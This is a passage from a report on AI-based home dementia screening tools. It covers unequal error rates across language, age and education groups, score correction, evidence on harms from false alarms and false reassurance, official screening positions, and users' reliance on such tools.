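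Sometimes a developer should not give a result. The REAL AD team withheld blood results from its volunteers because nobody had clinically validated the cut-offs. Michael Schöll, who presented the study, called this ethically difficult because people were asking for their results. He plans to inform them once the tests are cleared for use.

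## Errors that fall more heavily on some groups

A home screening tool may make more errors for some groups than others, and some people may be unable to use it at all. Dementia is also more common in some groups, so a higher flag rate in one group may reflect more dementia rather than more errors. Overall accuracy is not enough to tell these possibilities apart.

### What an overall figure hides

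Suppose 1,000 unimpaired people take a test, of whom 900 speak only English and 100 also speak another language. The test wrongly flags 14% of the monolingual speakers (126 people) and 32% of the multilingual speakers (32 people). Its overall specificity is 84%, but its specificity for multilingual speakers is 68%.

The overall figure also leaves out people who never finish, such as multilingual users who cannot follow the instructions.

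Differences in dementia risk between groups complicate comparisons of a tool's results. *Risk factors, ethnicity and dementia* followed volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Black participants developed dementia at 1.43 times the rate of White participants, after adjustment for age, sex and deprivation. South Asian participants showed no clear difference from White participants. An accurate tool should therefore flag a larger share of Black users than of White users of the same age. Adjusting it to give both groups the same share of positive results would make it miss more Black users with dementia.

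The groups most affected by screening errors may already be waiting longer for a diagnosis. *Associations of Individual- and Neighborhood-Level Factors with Racial and Ethnic Disparities* studied 3,429 older Americans whose survey results indicated dementia. The odds of a timely diagnosis were 29% lower for Black people and 39% lower for Hispanic people than for White people.

### The CognoMemory study

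The most direct evidence of unequal errors in a home tool comes from CognoMemory, the speech agent mentioned earlier. In *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers*, Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings from 1,395 people in the UK. An on-screen virtual agent gave each person 14 spoken prompts. These included requests to talk about recent news, say which school they had attended and when they left, list words against the clock, describe pictures and read aloud.

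The Sheffield team trained its models mainly on 974 monolingual English speakers, of whom 56 had dementia and 150 had MCI. It then tested the models on 421 healthy people, including 202 multilingual speakers from four community centres in Sheffield and Bradford. Because everyone tested was healthy, every "impaired" result was a false positive.

| Test group | People | Average age | False positives | Labelled as dementia |
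|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolingual, younger | 163 | 48 | 12% | 4% |
| Monolingual, older | 56 | 83 | 16% | 5% |
| Chinese | 47 | 56 | 28% | 10% |
| South Asian, Bradford | 51 | 54 | 31% | 7% |
| South Asian, Sheffield | 50 | 52 | 35% | 25% |
| Somali | 54 | 41 | 37% | 12% |

Overall, the models wrongly flagged 13% of monolingual speakers and 33% of multilingual speakers.

Poor transcription probably isn't the main cause of the difference between groups. The team compared three speech recognisers (Whisper, Wav2Vec 2.0 and NeMo) with human transcripts and found no significant difference in accuracy between the language groups. The comparison could have missed a difference, because only 14 of the South Asian speakers had human transcripts. Whisper did look worse for Somali speakers, but the models used NeMo's transcripts, and NeMo's error rate was similar in the multilingual groups (37–43%)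 and in healthy monolingual speakers (39%).

The gap came mainly from the questions about news and school, the word-listing tasks and the reading task. What people talked about may explain part of the gap. Place names stood out in the answers of people with dementia, while healthy monolingual speakers also named prime ministers. South Asian speakers often mentioned Pakistan or Lahore. A model trained to associate place names with dementia could treat a correct answer, such as having gone to school in Lahore, as a sign of the disease. Pahar and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

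Models that used only the sound of the voice showed no significant gap between monolingual and multilingual speakers. On average, they correctly classified only 67% of these healthy people, wrongly flagging the rest. Monolingual speakers therefore had roughly the same error rate with these models as multilingual speakers had with the models that used words.

The study may even understate the problem for groups missing from the training data. Before testing each group, the team added four-fifths of that group's recordings, all labelled healthy, to the training set, which should have made false positives less likely.

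The study could not measure how many impaired multilingual speakers the tool would miss, because those the team approached did not speak enough English to complete the assessment. This is also an access problem. Recruiters struggled to find older multilingual people with sufficient English, so they removed the minimum age of 50, and many multilingual participants were much younger than typical users. The younger monolingual group makes the comparison fairer, but the groups may have differed in schooling. Recordings from shared spaces also often included helpers' voices and background noise.

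To see what the gap could mean for users, suppose that 10% of each group is impaired and that the tool finds 80% of them. The equal sensitivity is an assumption. For every 1,000 people:

| False positive rate | Impaired people flagged | Unimpaired people flagged | Positive result right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14%, typical of monolingual speakers | 80 | 126 | 39% |
| 32%, typical of multilingual speakers | 80 | 288 | 22% |

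### DementiaBank and other speech collections

Researchers train many speech models on DementiaBank, a shared archive of recordings from people with and without dementia. Braun and colleagues describe its Pitt corpus, recorded in American English, as the most widely used public resource in the field.

Pahar and colleagues also trained models on the Pitt corpus, in which people describe a picture, and tested them on CognoMemory's version of the same task. The models correctly classified 70% of healthy monolingual speakers and 58% of healthy multilingual speakers. All three types of model showed a significant gap, including the one that used only sound. When they trained the same types of model on CognoMemory's recordings, only one of the three showed a significant gap on this task.

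A larger and more varied collection can also have gaps. Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice of Equity*, tested two models on recordings from 2,058 people who spoke English, Spanish or Mandarin. All the Mandarin speakers had MCI, so both models learned to label Mandarin speakers as having MCI. The models' sensitivity for MCI in this group was therefore close to 100%, which could be mistaken for excellent performance.

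The models also classified people as healthy, having MCI or having Alzheimer's disease. They were right for about 46% of people over 80, compared with 77–83% in younger groups. One model identified only 12% of the over-80s with MCI. Accuracy was also lower for Spanish speakers than for English speakers (44–48% compared with 57–62%), but over 90% of the Spanish recordings were of people reading sentences aloud. Haghbin and colleagues suspect that this task reveals less about cognition than describing a picture does.

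In *Disentangling Acoustic Cues in Alzheimer's Pathology and Perception* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), models trained on the sound of Mandarin and Greek speech did no better than chance for Greek speakers or for men. Analysing everyone together could hide these failures.

### Schooling, hearing, accent, mood and devices

Education affects test scores almost as much as mild cognitive impairment (MCI) does. Wischmann, Logroscino and colleagues (2024), in *Consequences of age and education correction of cognitive screening tests*, used published data to simulate the use of the MoCA in Italy. By their formula, an unimpaired 80-year-old with five years of schooling scores about 20 out of 30 on average, and one with 17 years scores about 24. MCI lowers a score by about five points. A score below 26 usually counts as possible impairment, so the average unimpaired 80-year-old in either group would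 be flagged.

Developers of home tools often lack data from people with little schooling. Cognivue's developer did not test people with less than 12 years of schooling, and everyone in *Characterizing Performance on a Suite of English-Language NeuroUX Mobile Cognitive Tests*, a study of phone tests, had at least 12 years. In that study, 40 of the 43 people in their seventies were White. However, Haghbin and colleagues' models did worst for people with graduate degrees, perhaps because the data included few of them.

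A Norwegian study, *Hearing loss, hearing aid use, and performance on the Montreal cognitive assessment*, found that people with moderate or severe hearing loss scored lower on the MoCA than people with normal hearing. The results were similar when the researchers removed the items that depend on hearing, so misheard questions do not fully explain the lower scores. Some of these people may have real cognitive decline, and for them a positive result would be correct.

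Pahar and colleagues suggest that accent is partly why the models labelled a high share of Sheffield's South Asian speakers as having dementia. But those models worked from transcripts, so accent could affect them only through transcription errors. The team also tested only about 50 people in each South Asian group. Braun and colleagues' recordings included strong German dialects, but the patients also wore surgical masks, and the study did not measure the effect of dialect separately.

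**Low mood.** Studies of home tools provide little evidence on how often depression causes false alarms. CognoMemory's community recruitment excluded people with severe depression, and the BioCog study excluded patients whose difficulties clearly came from depression. In *Beyond the cut-off*, Jerjes and Harding (2026) advise clinicians to check mood, sleep, medication, hearing, sight and language before acting on a low score. An app could ask about most of these, but it would have to rely on the user's answers.

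**Unfamiliar devices.** In *Validity and reliability of a digital solution for cognitive assessment*, older adults who found a tablet test easier to use scored higher on it. Difficulty with the tablet may have lowered some people's scores, or people with weaker cognition may have found the tablet harder to use. But *The Use of Digital Neurocognitive Assessments to Assess Traumatic Brain Injury* found no major difference in BrainCheck scores between older emergency patients who were familiar with technology and those who were not. Almost half of the primary care patients in *Feasibility of digital multidomain cognitive testing in mild cognitive impairment* had never used a tablet, but only 5% mentioned trouble with the touchscreen. These patients had staff nearby, but home users would not.

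### People who never get a score

Unfamiliarity with technology may do more to stop people taking a test than to distort their scores. For *Predictors associated with the rate of completion of a remote cognitive assessment* (2026), Porta‐Mas, Sánchez‐Benavides and colleagues emailed 609 research volunteers an invitation to take FLAME, the set of online tests described earlier. Only 44% completed it. After adjustment for age, sex, education and income, people comfortable with technology had 2.3 times the odds of completing it. Older and less educated people tended to be less comfortable with technology.

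A home screening tool may also miss many people with cognitive impairment because they never start the test. *Patient-Related Barriers to Digital Technology Adoption in Alzheimer Disease*, a systematic review, reports that people with more advanced decline are less able to use digital devices and less willing to join studies that involve them. In *Digital cognition plus plasma p‐Tau217 and Aβ42/40 powerfully predict Alzheimer's progression*, the 81 participants without digital test results were older, had less education and scored lower on the MMSE than the 375 who had them.

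The choice of device also affects who can take part. Chan, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Technology access and preferences for remote assessments at Alzheimer's Disease Research Centers*, surveyed 3,803 people at 17 US centres. About 61% of White participants and 55% of other participants went online with a laptop. Smartphone use did not differ significantly, at 69% and 66%. Schooling made more difference to laptop access among participants who were not White. These volunteers averaged more than 16 years of education, so the gaps are probably wider among the general public.

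### Separate norms and separate cut-offs

A common remedy is to compare each person with unimpaired people like them. The corrected score is:

(person's score − average score of unimpaired people of the same age and education) / standard deviation

In Wischmann and colleagues' model, an 80-year-old with five years of schooling who scores 20 on the MoCA is average for their group, while an 80-year-old with 17 years of schooling and the same score is about 1.4 standard deviations below average for theirs. A rule that flags anyone more than one standard deviation below their group's average would flag only the second person.

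Correction makes errors more even but finds fewer cases overall. The table shows how well the simulated MoCA distinguishes MCI from normal cognition, with cut-offs that give the same overall specificity:

| Group | Raw: sensitivity | Raw: specificity | Corrected: sensitivity | Corrected: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 85% | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| Aged 55–59, 17 years of schooling | 30% | 99% | 78% | 84% |
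| Aged 85–89, 5 years of schooling | 98% | 35% | 78% | 84% |

The raw score looks better overall, but it misses most younger graduates with MCI and flags most unimpaired people in the oldest, least educated group. Its overall sensitivity is high because most people with MCI are old or have little schooling. Unimpaired people are less likely to be old or have little schooling, so the high false positive rate in those groups has less effect on overall specificity.

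Piccininni, Rohmann and colleagues (2022) explain in *Should Cognitive Screening Tests Be Corrected for Age and Education?* why correcting scores for schooling loses information. Little schooling lowers test scores, but it also raises the risk of impairment. A low raw score therefore reflects both a person's performance and part of their risk, and correction removes the part due to risk. If schooling affected scores but not risk, correction would remove only noise and make the test more accurate.

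The objection to adjusting scores matters most when the adjustment hides real impairment. Leist, Teyssier and Mur (2026), in *Methodological innovations in studying marginalized populations in research on neurodegeneration and ageing*, warn that norms can set a stricter threshold for diagnosis in groups that already have more illness and less care. They also point out that a wrong diagnosis can lead to stigma or job loss. Instead of correcting the score, a developer could combine it with age and education to estimate the person's chance of impairment. This would keep the information about risk but still flag less educated people more often.

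Norms based on race are harder to defend. *Neuropsychological test performance of former American football players* explains that, under these norms, a Black person must score lower than a White person to be considered impaired. The US National Football League used such norms to decide compensation for brain injuries, then dropped them. Jerjes and Harding would rather improve the test, but they accept adjustment for measured circumstances such as schooling if developers report how it changes errors. They consider race, used as a stand-in for biology, the least defensible basis for a cut-off.

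Setting a separate cut-off for each group has much the same effect as correcting scores. Suppose a tool finds 80% of impaired multilingual speakers but wrongly flags 32% of unimpaired ones, and the scores of impaired and unimpaired speakers follow bell curves of equal width. A stricter cut-off could reduce the share wrongly flagged to 14%, but the tool would then find only about 59% of impaired speakers. It would still distinguish impaired from unimpaired speakers less well in this group, and more of its errors would be missed cases. CognoMemory's developers cannot yet choose such a cut-off responsibly, because they have no recordings from impaired multilingual speakers.

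Haghbin and colleagues tried group-specific cut-offs on real recordings. With these, one model correctly classified 59% of over-80s, up from 46%, but its accuracy for people aged 46–65 fell to 68%.

### More varied data and tasks without language

More varied training data could improve the model itself, which a new cut-off cannot do. Haghbin and colleagues gave more weight in training to combinations of group and diagnosis that were rare in their data. Accuracy for people over 80 rose from 46% to 59% in one model and to 55% in the other. Adding artificially altered voices brought the better model to 61%, but its accuracy for Spanish speakers stayed at about 43%.

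The main obstacle is a shortage of recordings and test results from impaired people in minority groups. *Population-specific dementia risk prediction using deep transfer learning in diverse populations* covered 490,031 UK Biobank participants, but only 133 Black and 152 Asian participants developed dementia, compared with 7,745 White participants. Researchers also often omit the information needed to check for bias. *A world view*, a 2026 review, found that only 20% of neuropsychological studies reported the language of testing.

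Tasks without language avoid some of these problems but can introduce others. Drawing a clock requires no conversation, yet Jerjes and Harding cite a systematic review in which education and literacy affected performance in most analyses. Sound-only speech models do not analyse vocabulary, but CognoMemory's version wrongly flagged about a third of healthy people. *Evaluation of the non-auditory neurocognitive test MoCA-HI for hearing-impaired* (Völter, Fricke and colleagues, 2022) assesses a German MoCA for people with hearing loss. The test does not depend on hearing, but its users still need to understand German. Fastball needs little language, but it has not yet been shown to be free of educational bias.

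## Harm from false alarms and false reassurance

The app could wrongly flag Ruth, the user described earlier, or wrongly reassure her. If it flags her when she is unimpaired, she and her daughter may worry, and her doctor may order blood tests and a scan. If the doctor also records a possible impairment, that note could later affect her driving licence, her insurance or her work.

Now suppose that Ruth has early dementia but the app finds no sign of it. She may put off seeing a doctor, who might have found a thyroid problem that was making her memory worse, or prescribed a drug approved only for early disease. When her daughter brings up the missed appointments again, Ruth can use her score to argue that nothing is wrong.

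The home studies described earlier measured accuracy, repeatability and drop-out, but not how wrong results affected people. The evidence on harm comes mainly from screening in clinics, and much of the rest is argument rather than data.

| Possible harm | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| **False alarm:** distress | Measured in clinic screening, as an average over everyone screened |
| More tests | Measured after digital screening in clinics |
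| Unnecessary drugs | Side effects measured in patients with a diagnosis; the link to false alarms is argued |
| A label in the medical record | Argued; researchers have counted diagnoses after clinic screening, but not wrong ones |
| Effects on driving, insurance or work | Argued |
| **False reassurance:** delayed help | Argued; one clinic study counted later diagnoses, but not delays |
| Missed treatable causes | Argued |
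| Missed treatment | Argued; drug benefits measured in people who already had symptoms |
| Relatives' concerns dismissed | Argued |

### The CHOICE trial

The best evidence on distress comes from CHOICE, a randomised trial that Indiana University researchers ran in primary care clinics from 2012 to 2016. They assigned 2,008 patients aged 65 or over to screening and 1,997 to no screening. They screened patients with two short tests, the Memory Impairment Screen and the Mini-Cog, and offered a diagnostic assessment to anyone who tested positive on either.

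In *Risks and benefits of screening for dementia in primary care*, Fowler, Perkins and colleagues (2020) found almost no difference between the screened and unscreened groups. After one month, average depression scores differed by 0.23 points on a 27-point scale and anxiety scores by 0.09 points on a 21-point scale. Both differences were within the range the researchers had set in advance as equivalent. Quality of life was also about the same after a year. But screening brought no measurable benefit either, as the groups did not differ in healthcare use, planning for future care or how often physicians recognised dementia.

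A randomized trial of dementia screening makes widespread distress unlikely, at least among people willing to take part, but it provides little evidence about people who receive a false alarm, the group that matters most here. Malaz Boustani, the trial's principal investigator, therefore overstates the result when he says in IU School of Medicine's *First randomized clinical trial found no harms from dementia screening* (2020) that "we have scientifically negated the concern that dementia screening may be harmful".

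An average over everyone screened can hide harm to the few who test positive. About 5% tested positive in a later Indiana trial. If the share was similar in CHOICE, and a positive result raised anxiety by two points, the average for the whole screened group would rise by only 0.1 points, close to the 0.09-point gap between the groups.

Most people who tested positive in the trial never found out whether the result was right, because they refused the diagnostic assessment. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises on preventive care, reports in *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (2020) that 66% refused, while the university gives 70%. The task force also notes that 38% of the people the researchers considered for the trial declined to join, and that 42% of the quality-of-life data were missing after a year.

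The university also reports fewer hospital admissions among people who accepted the assessment and then received coordinated dementia care than among unscreened patients who later developed impairment. But people who chose to be assessed may have been healthier or better supported to begin with.

CHOICE also predates AI home tools, and a clinic backed every result. The trial's protocol (Fowler, Harrawood and colleagues, 2014, *The Indiana University Cognitive Health Outcomes Investigation of the Comparative Effectiveness*) provided for referring people who screened positive to a dementia care programme. Patients could refuse the referral, but they knew where to go. Someone who gets a positive result from an app at night may have nobody to ask until the morning, or may not have a regular doctor.

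Refusal may be an even bigger problem at home. In an earlier Indiana study of about 500 older adults, two-thirds of those who screened positive also refused further evaluation, and people living alone were the least likely to accept it, according to Medical Xpress' *Study IDs traits of those who screen positive for dementia* (2015). Someone whose false alarm is never checked may believe for years that they have early dementia.

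### Effects on relatives

A second Indiana trial looked at the relatives most likely to become carers. It followed 1,808 pairs, each a patient aged 65 or over and a family member, for two years. The researchers randomly assigned pairs to no screening, screening alone, or screening with referral for diagnostic follow-up (Thompson, 2026, *Dementia Screening Safe For Families, Trial Finds*).

Screening alone is closer to what an app offers. Relatives in the screened groups were no more depressed or anxious than those in the unscreened group, and their quality of life was no worse, but they were no better prepared for caring. Nicole Fowler, who led the study, says in IU School of Medicine's *Study sheds new light on impact of Alzheimer’s screening for caregivers* (2026) that early diagnosis may help carers when it leads to assessment, treatment and continuing support, "not simply when a screening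 test is offered".

As in CHOICE, the averages in this trial could hide even a severe effect on the families of patients who tested positive. If the three groups were about equal in size, some 1,200 patients were screened and only about 60 of them tested positive. The average would mostly reflect the other 1,140 families, and fewer than 60 families would have experienced a false alarm.

### What people felt about a tablet test

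Doerr, Orwig and colleagues (2025) gave a tablet test to 150 patients at a clinic in Massachusetts (*Digital Assessment of Cognitive Health in Outpatient Primary Care*). In the test, made by the company Linus Health, people remember three words and draw a clock, and a machine-learning model scores their performance. Seven patients scored in the impaired range and 40 were borderline.

Of the 149 patients who completed a survey after the test, eight said that it had made them feel worried or anxious and one said that it had made them feel sad or depressed. When asked whether they wanted their results, 130 said yes and 11 said no. The survey shows that taking the test upset few patients, but they answered before seeing their doctor or learning their scores, so it does not show how they would have reacted to a positive result, right or wrong.

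The participants were unusually willing, as 160 of 1,469 eligible patients accepted the invitation. About three-quarters of those who took part had a college degree. One of the seven doctors described the stress of telling patients about poor scores, and another worried that anxiety, other illnesses or language barriers might produce false positives.

A test can also cause distress if it is unsuitable for the person taking it. The Down's Syndrome Association, a UK charity, says calls to its helpline show that clinicians often give the MMSE to people with a learning disability, most of whom cannot use it. It says this causes distress and can make people reluctant to engage. Its statement, a consultation response in the UK National Screening Committee's *Evidence Map on Population Screening for Dementia* (2025), is based on experience rather than measurement, but the same problem could easily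 occur with an app that anyone can download.

### More tests

The doctors in Massachusetts placed 84 orders for tests or referrals within 20 days of the tablet assessment. Most were cheap blood tests, including 35 for thyroid function and 26 for vitamin B12. The orders also included six brain scans and three referrals to neurology. The doctors would probably have placed some of these orders anyway, especially the thyroid tests, but Doerr and colleagues had no comparison group to show how many. They also did not separate orders for patients with impairment from orders for those without.

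A randomised trial gives a better idea of how much extra testing digital screening causes. *Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care* (Boustani, Ben Miled and Owora, 2025) covered 5,325 patients aged 65 or over at nine clinics in Indianapolis. Some clinics continued as usual, while others used an algorithm that searches health records for signs of dementia, either alone or with a questionnaire that patients fill in about themselves.

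| Clinics | Patients with a diagnostic work-up within a year | Patients with a new dementia diagnosis within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 29.0% | 12.4% |
| Algorithm alone | 27.8% | 10.3% |
| Algorithm and questionnaire | 36.7% | 15.4% |

Before statistical adjustment, the combined approach led to about 77 more work-ups and 31 more diagnoses per 1,000 patients than usual care. If every extra diagnosis followed an extra work-up, about 46 of the 77 extra work-ups did not lead to a diagnosis. Those patients had blood tests, cognitive tests or scans, and some will have worried while they waited. The algorithm alone made no clear difference to the number of work-ups or diagnoses, perhaps because doctors did not act on it.

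The trial counted diagnoses but did not establish whether they were correct or whether the patients were better off. The usual-care diagnosis rate of 12.4% in one year is high for patients with an average age of 71, so the accuracy of those diagnoses matters more.

When seven Indiana clinics introduced the Linus Health test, doctors asked for so much help with patients it had flagged that the project added a nurse in its third month. *Feasibility and Acceptability of Implementing a Digital Cognitive Assessment for Alzheimer Disease* (Fowler, Hammers and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1,722 patients completed the test there. The test classed 236 as impaired and another 628 as borderline. Within 90 days, about five of the 236 were newly diagnosed with dementia and 12 with mild cognitive impairment. Home screening could create even more work for clinics, because they do not control how many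 people test themselves.

Some of the other 219 may have had impairment that nobody investigated, and a full assessment can take longer than 90 days, so they were not necessarily false alarms. But three months after a poor score, most of the 219 had no diagnosis to explain it. An app that sends people to their doctor could leave many users in the same position.

### Labels, drugs and daily life

If a doctor accepts a false alarm and records a diagnosis, the harm can last longer than the patient's worry. The wrong diagnosis is most likely to be MCI because, as described earlier, clinicians often disagree about it. A correct MCI diagnosis can also become outdated. The USPSTF cites studies in which 10–40% of people with MCI returned to normal cognition within about four to five years, but the diagnosis may stay in their records unless someone removes it.

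A wrong diagnosis can also lead people to take drugs that have no prospect of helping them. Doctors prescribe cholinesterase inhibitors, such as donepezil, to people with Alzheimer's dementia. In the trials that the USPSTF reviewed, people taking these drugs had more side effects than people on placebo, and more of them stopped treatment. Some trials reported a slow heartbeat, fainting and falls. Four trials of donepezil or another drug, memantine, in 1,919 people with MCI found no improvement in overall cognition, and people with no impairment have even less to gain.

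A false alarm from an app could also lead a doctor to stop looking for other explanations for a patient's symptoms. The Down's Syndrome Association warns that clinicians sometimes make a similar mistake with people who have Down's syndrome, assuming that any change is dementia when the cause is something treatable, such as depression, an infection or a drug interaction.

Effects on work, insurance and driving are plausible, but they are supported mostly by argument rather than data. *What older adults do with the results of dementia screening programs* lists employment and insurance among the concerns of people who oppose screening. The USPSTF is updating its advice, and its research plan, *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (2025), includes a search for effects on insurance, driving privileges and independence. For harms of screening, the review will include randomised and non-randomised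 controlled studies but not case reports. It would therefore exclude a published account of someone who lost a job after buying a consumer test, which could prove that the harm happens but not how often.

The size of these effects must depend on local rules and on who sees the result. A score that stays on Ruth's phone is unlikely to affect her insurance, but one that an app sends straight to her medical record might.

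### What people told a true result can teach

Few studies isolate the effects of false alarms. Studies of people who were correctly diagnosed offer indirect evidence, but the USPSTF found that their results conflict. In some studies, people who knew they had been diagnosed with cognitive impairment had more stress and depression and a lower quality of life. Other studies found no such association.

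Bergqvist, Bastholm-Rahmner and colleagues (2025) interviewed four people with dementia and 11 family carers in Stockholm for *Challenges and needs in dementia care*. Many had suspected dementia, but the diagnosis still came as a shock. For one carer it was also a relief, because it confirmed what the family had thought. Much of the later distress arose because many heard nothing after the memory clinic handed them back to primary care, and had to make contact themselves. The group was small and recruited through a dementia charity, but their accounts suggest that people can suffer from a lack of follow-up as well as from the diagnosis itself. An app that gives only a score would leave its users without follow-up from the start.

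Researchers have also studied how people react to learning that they carry APOE ε4, a gene variant linked to a higher risk of Alzheimer's disease, or that they have amyloid in the brain. These studies are useful evidence about how people live with an unwelcome risk, but a poor guide to how they react to mistaken results, because a positive memory test suggests that something is already wrong, while a gene test shows only what might happen. People in disclosure studies have also agreed in advance to learn their status, usually with counselling.

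No one later tells them that the result was a mistake, either. The harm from a false alarm depends heavily on that correction. If a clinician clears Ruth after three weeks and she stops worrying, the harm is modest. But Benjamin Bensadon, a geriatrics academic at the University of Florida, told Advisory Board (2020), a healthcare research firm, that a positive result can make someone wary about their memory "for the rest of their life". This was his judgement, not a finding. To test it, researchers would have to measure people's worry before a false alarm, after it, and again after a clinician had cleared them.

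### False reassurance

False reassurance is harder to detect than a false alarm. Someone who gets a false alarm may see a doctor, have a scan and find out that the result was wrong, but a negative result usually leads to no follow-up. If a doctor diagnoses dementia two years later, it will look like a new illness, and the doctor may never learn that the patient had a negative result from an app. Delays are also common without any app, so it is hard to tell which ones a negative result caused. The USPSTF cites estimates that doctors have not recognised dementia in 29–76% of primary care patients who have it.

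In the Massachusetts study, 16 of the 143 patients who did not score in the impaired range later received a diagnosis of cognitive impairment, compared with four of the seven who scored in that range. This means 16 of the 20 patients who were later diagnosed had not had a positive result. Some of the 16 may have been borderline, and others may have become impaired after the test. There may also have been more missed cases, because the researchers did not give everyone a full assessment. The study does not show whether any of the 16 waited longer for help because of their score.

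CHOICE does not resolve this either. Physicians recognised dementia about equally often in the screened and unscreened groups, which could mean that screening had little effect, or that it sped up diagnosis for some people and delayed it for others.

The harm from a delayed diagnosis depends on what the person misses in the meantime. Finding dementia early can reveal reversible causes and give families time to plan, but the USPSTF says trials have not clearly shown that screening provides these benefits. The older dementia drugs have small effects. In principle, the newer anti-amyloid drugs make delay more harmful, but their trials did not recruit people through home screening.

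The argument is stronger for someone with symptoms. The USPSTF's doubts apply to people without recognised signs of impairment, and it advises clinicians to evaluate anyone with such signs. When Ruth is missing appointments, a doctor should assess her whatever her score on the app. One GP told the UK consultation that they use short tests mainly to reassure people with minor memory problems, and investigate serious lapses "irrespective of the tool". An app that has only the test score cannot distinguish minor problems from serious lapses.

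Bergqvist and colleagues cite research showing that a relative is usually the first to seek help, often after the family has long explained the symptoms away as normal. A falsely reassuring score could prolong that delay. It could also give a person who lacks insight into their condition a reason to dismiss other people's correct concerns.

### A trial that would measure both harms

To measure false reassurance, researchers need to find people whom the tool wrongly cleared and compare them with similar people who never received the reassuring result. One possible trial would work like this:

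1. Ten thousand older people take the home test. Half of them, chosen at random, get their result immediately. The software stores the other half's answers without scoring them. Everyone receives the same advice to see a doctor about any concern.
2. A year later, the researchers score the stored answers, which reveals whom the tool would have cleared.
3. Clinicians who do not know anyone's score or group assess all the participants.
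4. Among the impaired people whom the tool cleared or would have cleared, the researchers compare how many sought help during the year, how soon they did so, and what treatable causes their doctors found. They also ask relatives whether anyone used the result to dismiss their concerns.

Leaving the answers unscored is important because, if the researchers scored everything and contacted only people with positive results, the others would guess that they had been cleared. Leaving them unscored also means that nobody would be withholding a positive result they knew about.

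Suppose that 10% of participants are impaired and the tool has a sensitivity of 80%, as in the earlier example. The tool would miss about 100 impaired people in each group, which would give the trial a better than 80% chance of detecting a fall in help-seeking from 50% to 30%. Detecting a fall to 40% would take nearly four times as many participants. A few people would become impaired during the year, but randomisation should spread them evenly between the groups.

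The same trial could measure harm from false alarms. At 85% specificity, the tool would flag about 675 unimpaired people in the first half, and about as many in the second half would have stored answers that the tool would have flagged. Comparing these two groups would show how much distress, testing and mislabelling the false alarms caused, without averaging in everyone the tool cleared.

The trial would be expensive, mostly because of the 10,000 assessments. An online panel like the one in India would reduce the cost. Assessing only a random sample of the people cleared would reduce it further, but would make the results less precise.

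### Official positions on screening

Neither the US nor the UK advisory body recommends screening older people who have no symptoms, but their positions differ. In 2020 the US Preventive Services Task Force found too little evidence to weigh the benefits against the harms. It stresses that this is not a recommendation against screening.

The task force's update will consider screening at home as well as in clinics. However, it will exclude blood tests and cover only the MoCA, the MMSE and tests that take less than five minutes and have at least two published studies. Many of the home tools described earlier, including online batteries and finger-prick kits, therefore fall outside it. The panel's membership is also changing. Gleeson (2026), in *Kennedy appoints 8 new US Preventive Services Task Force members*, reports that the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., appointed the eight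 in September, nearly four months after he dismissed the panel's two vice chairs.

The UK National Screening Committee recommends against population screening for dementia. It restated this position in November 2025, citing the lack of an accurate and reliable test and the limited treatments, according to *Minutes published of UK NSC November 2025 meeting* (2026). Its reviewers found 45 new studies of tests and 51 of treatments, but no treatment study of people whose mild cognitive impairment was found through a population screening programme. An earlier review for the committee also noted that few people in US studies accepted further assessment after a positive result. The committee's advice does not cover people who go to their GP with symptoms.

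Several organisations that campaign for people with dementia agreed, including the Alzheimer's Society and Alzheimer's Research UK. Dementia UK, a charity that provides specialist nurses, also endorsed the recommendation but disputed part of the reasoning. It argues that the lack of disease-modifying drugs is a poor reason to rule out screening, because carer education, emotional support and planning can help families even without such drugs. It wants the committee to review the evidence every year and consider screening high-risk groups. But it also says that harm can come from "failing to provide adequate support after a positive screen", which is a serious objection to selling tests without follow-up support.

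Campaigners in the United States are pressing harder for earlier detection. In a letter to members of Congress published by the National Consumers League (2026), the LEAD Coalition and the Alzheimer's Association back a bill that would let Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, cover blood tests for dementia screening once regulators authorise them. They say nearly four in five Americans would want to know they had Alzheimer's disease before symptoms became disruptive. They also point to new drugs and to evidence that lifestyle changes can reduce risk.

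Some supporters of screening argue that people have a right to know about their own health and to decide what to do about it. That is a good reason not to withhold an accurate result from someone who wants it. It is a weaker reason to offer a test whose positive results are mostly wrong, because people who want the truth may get a false alarm instead.

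## Users' trust and the risk of over-reliance

The harm a wrong result does depends partly on how the person responds to it. A falsely reassuring score causes no delay if the person sees a doctor anyway. Researchers often study this by asking people whether they trust a tool or would use it, but the answers do not predict very well what people do when the tool is wrong.

### Trust, acceptance and reliance

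Four ideas are easy to confuse:

- Trust is an attitude, the belief that a tool will help in an uncertain situation.
- Trustworthiness is how far the tool deserves that belief, which depends on its accuracy for the use in question.
- Acceptance is willingness to use the tool, or to keep using it.
- Reliance is behaviour, such as booking or cancelling an appointment because of a result.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Someone may distrust an app but act on its score because they cannot get an appointment, or trust it and see a doctor whatever the score. Acceptance is an even weaker guide to reliance, since a person can enjoy a monthly memory test and ignore every result.

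People rely on a tool appropriately when they follow its correct results and doubt its wrong ones. To measure this, an experiment has to include some wrong advice and count separately how often people follow it, because counting overall agreement is not enough. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, of whom 10% are impaired, if everyone simply accepted their result, 845 would hold the right belief without having exercised any judgement, and the other 155 would be mistaken.

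*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) measured how often community health workers in India followed a chatbot's answers. In clear-cut cases, they followed 84.7% of its correct answers but also 58.7% of its incorrect ones. With a version that wrote in the formal style of a health department, they followed 90.5% of correct answers and 9.1% of incorrect ones. A chattier version encouraged quick acceptance of its answers.

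Those workers could compare each answer with what they already knew, but someone who takes a memory test at home can only compare the score with daily life, such as missed appointments or unpaid bills, and with what other people have noticed. So well-matched reliance on a home test mostly means giving the result no more weight than its predictive value justifies, and seeing a doctor about symptoms whatever the score.

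*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also counts inappropriately handing over a decision as over-reliance. By that definition, someone with worrying symptoms relies too much on an app if they let it decide whether they need a doctor, even if its score is right.

### Interviews about an imagined tool

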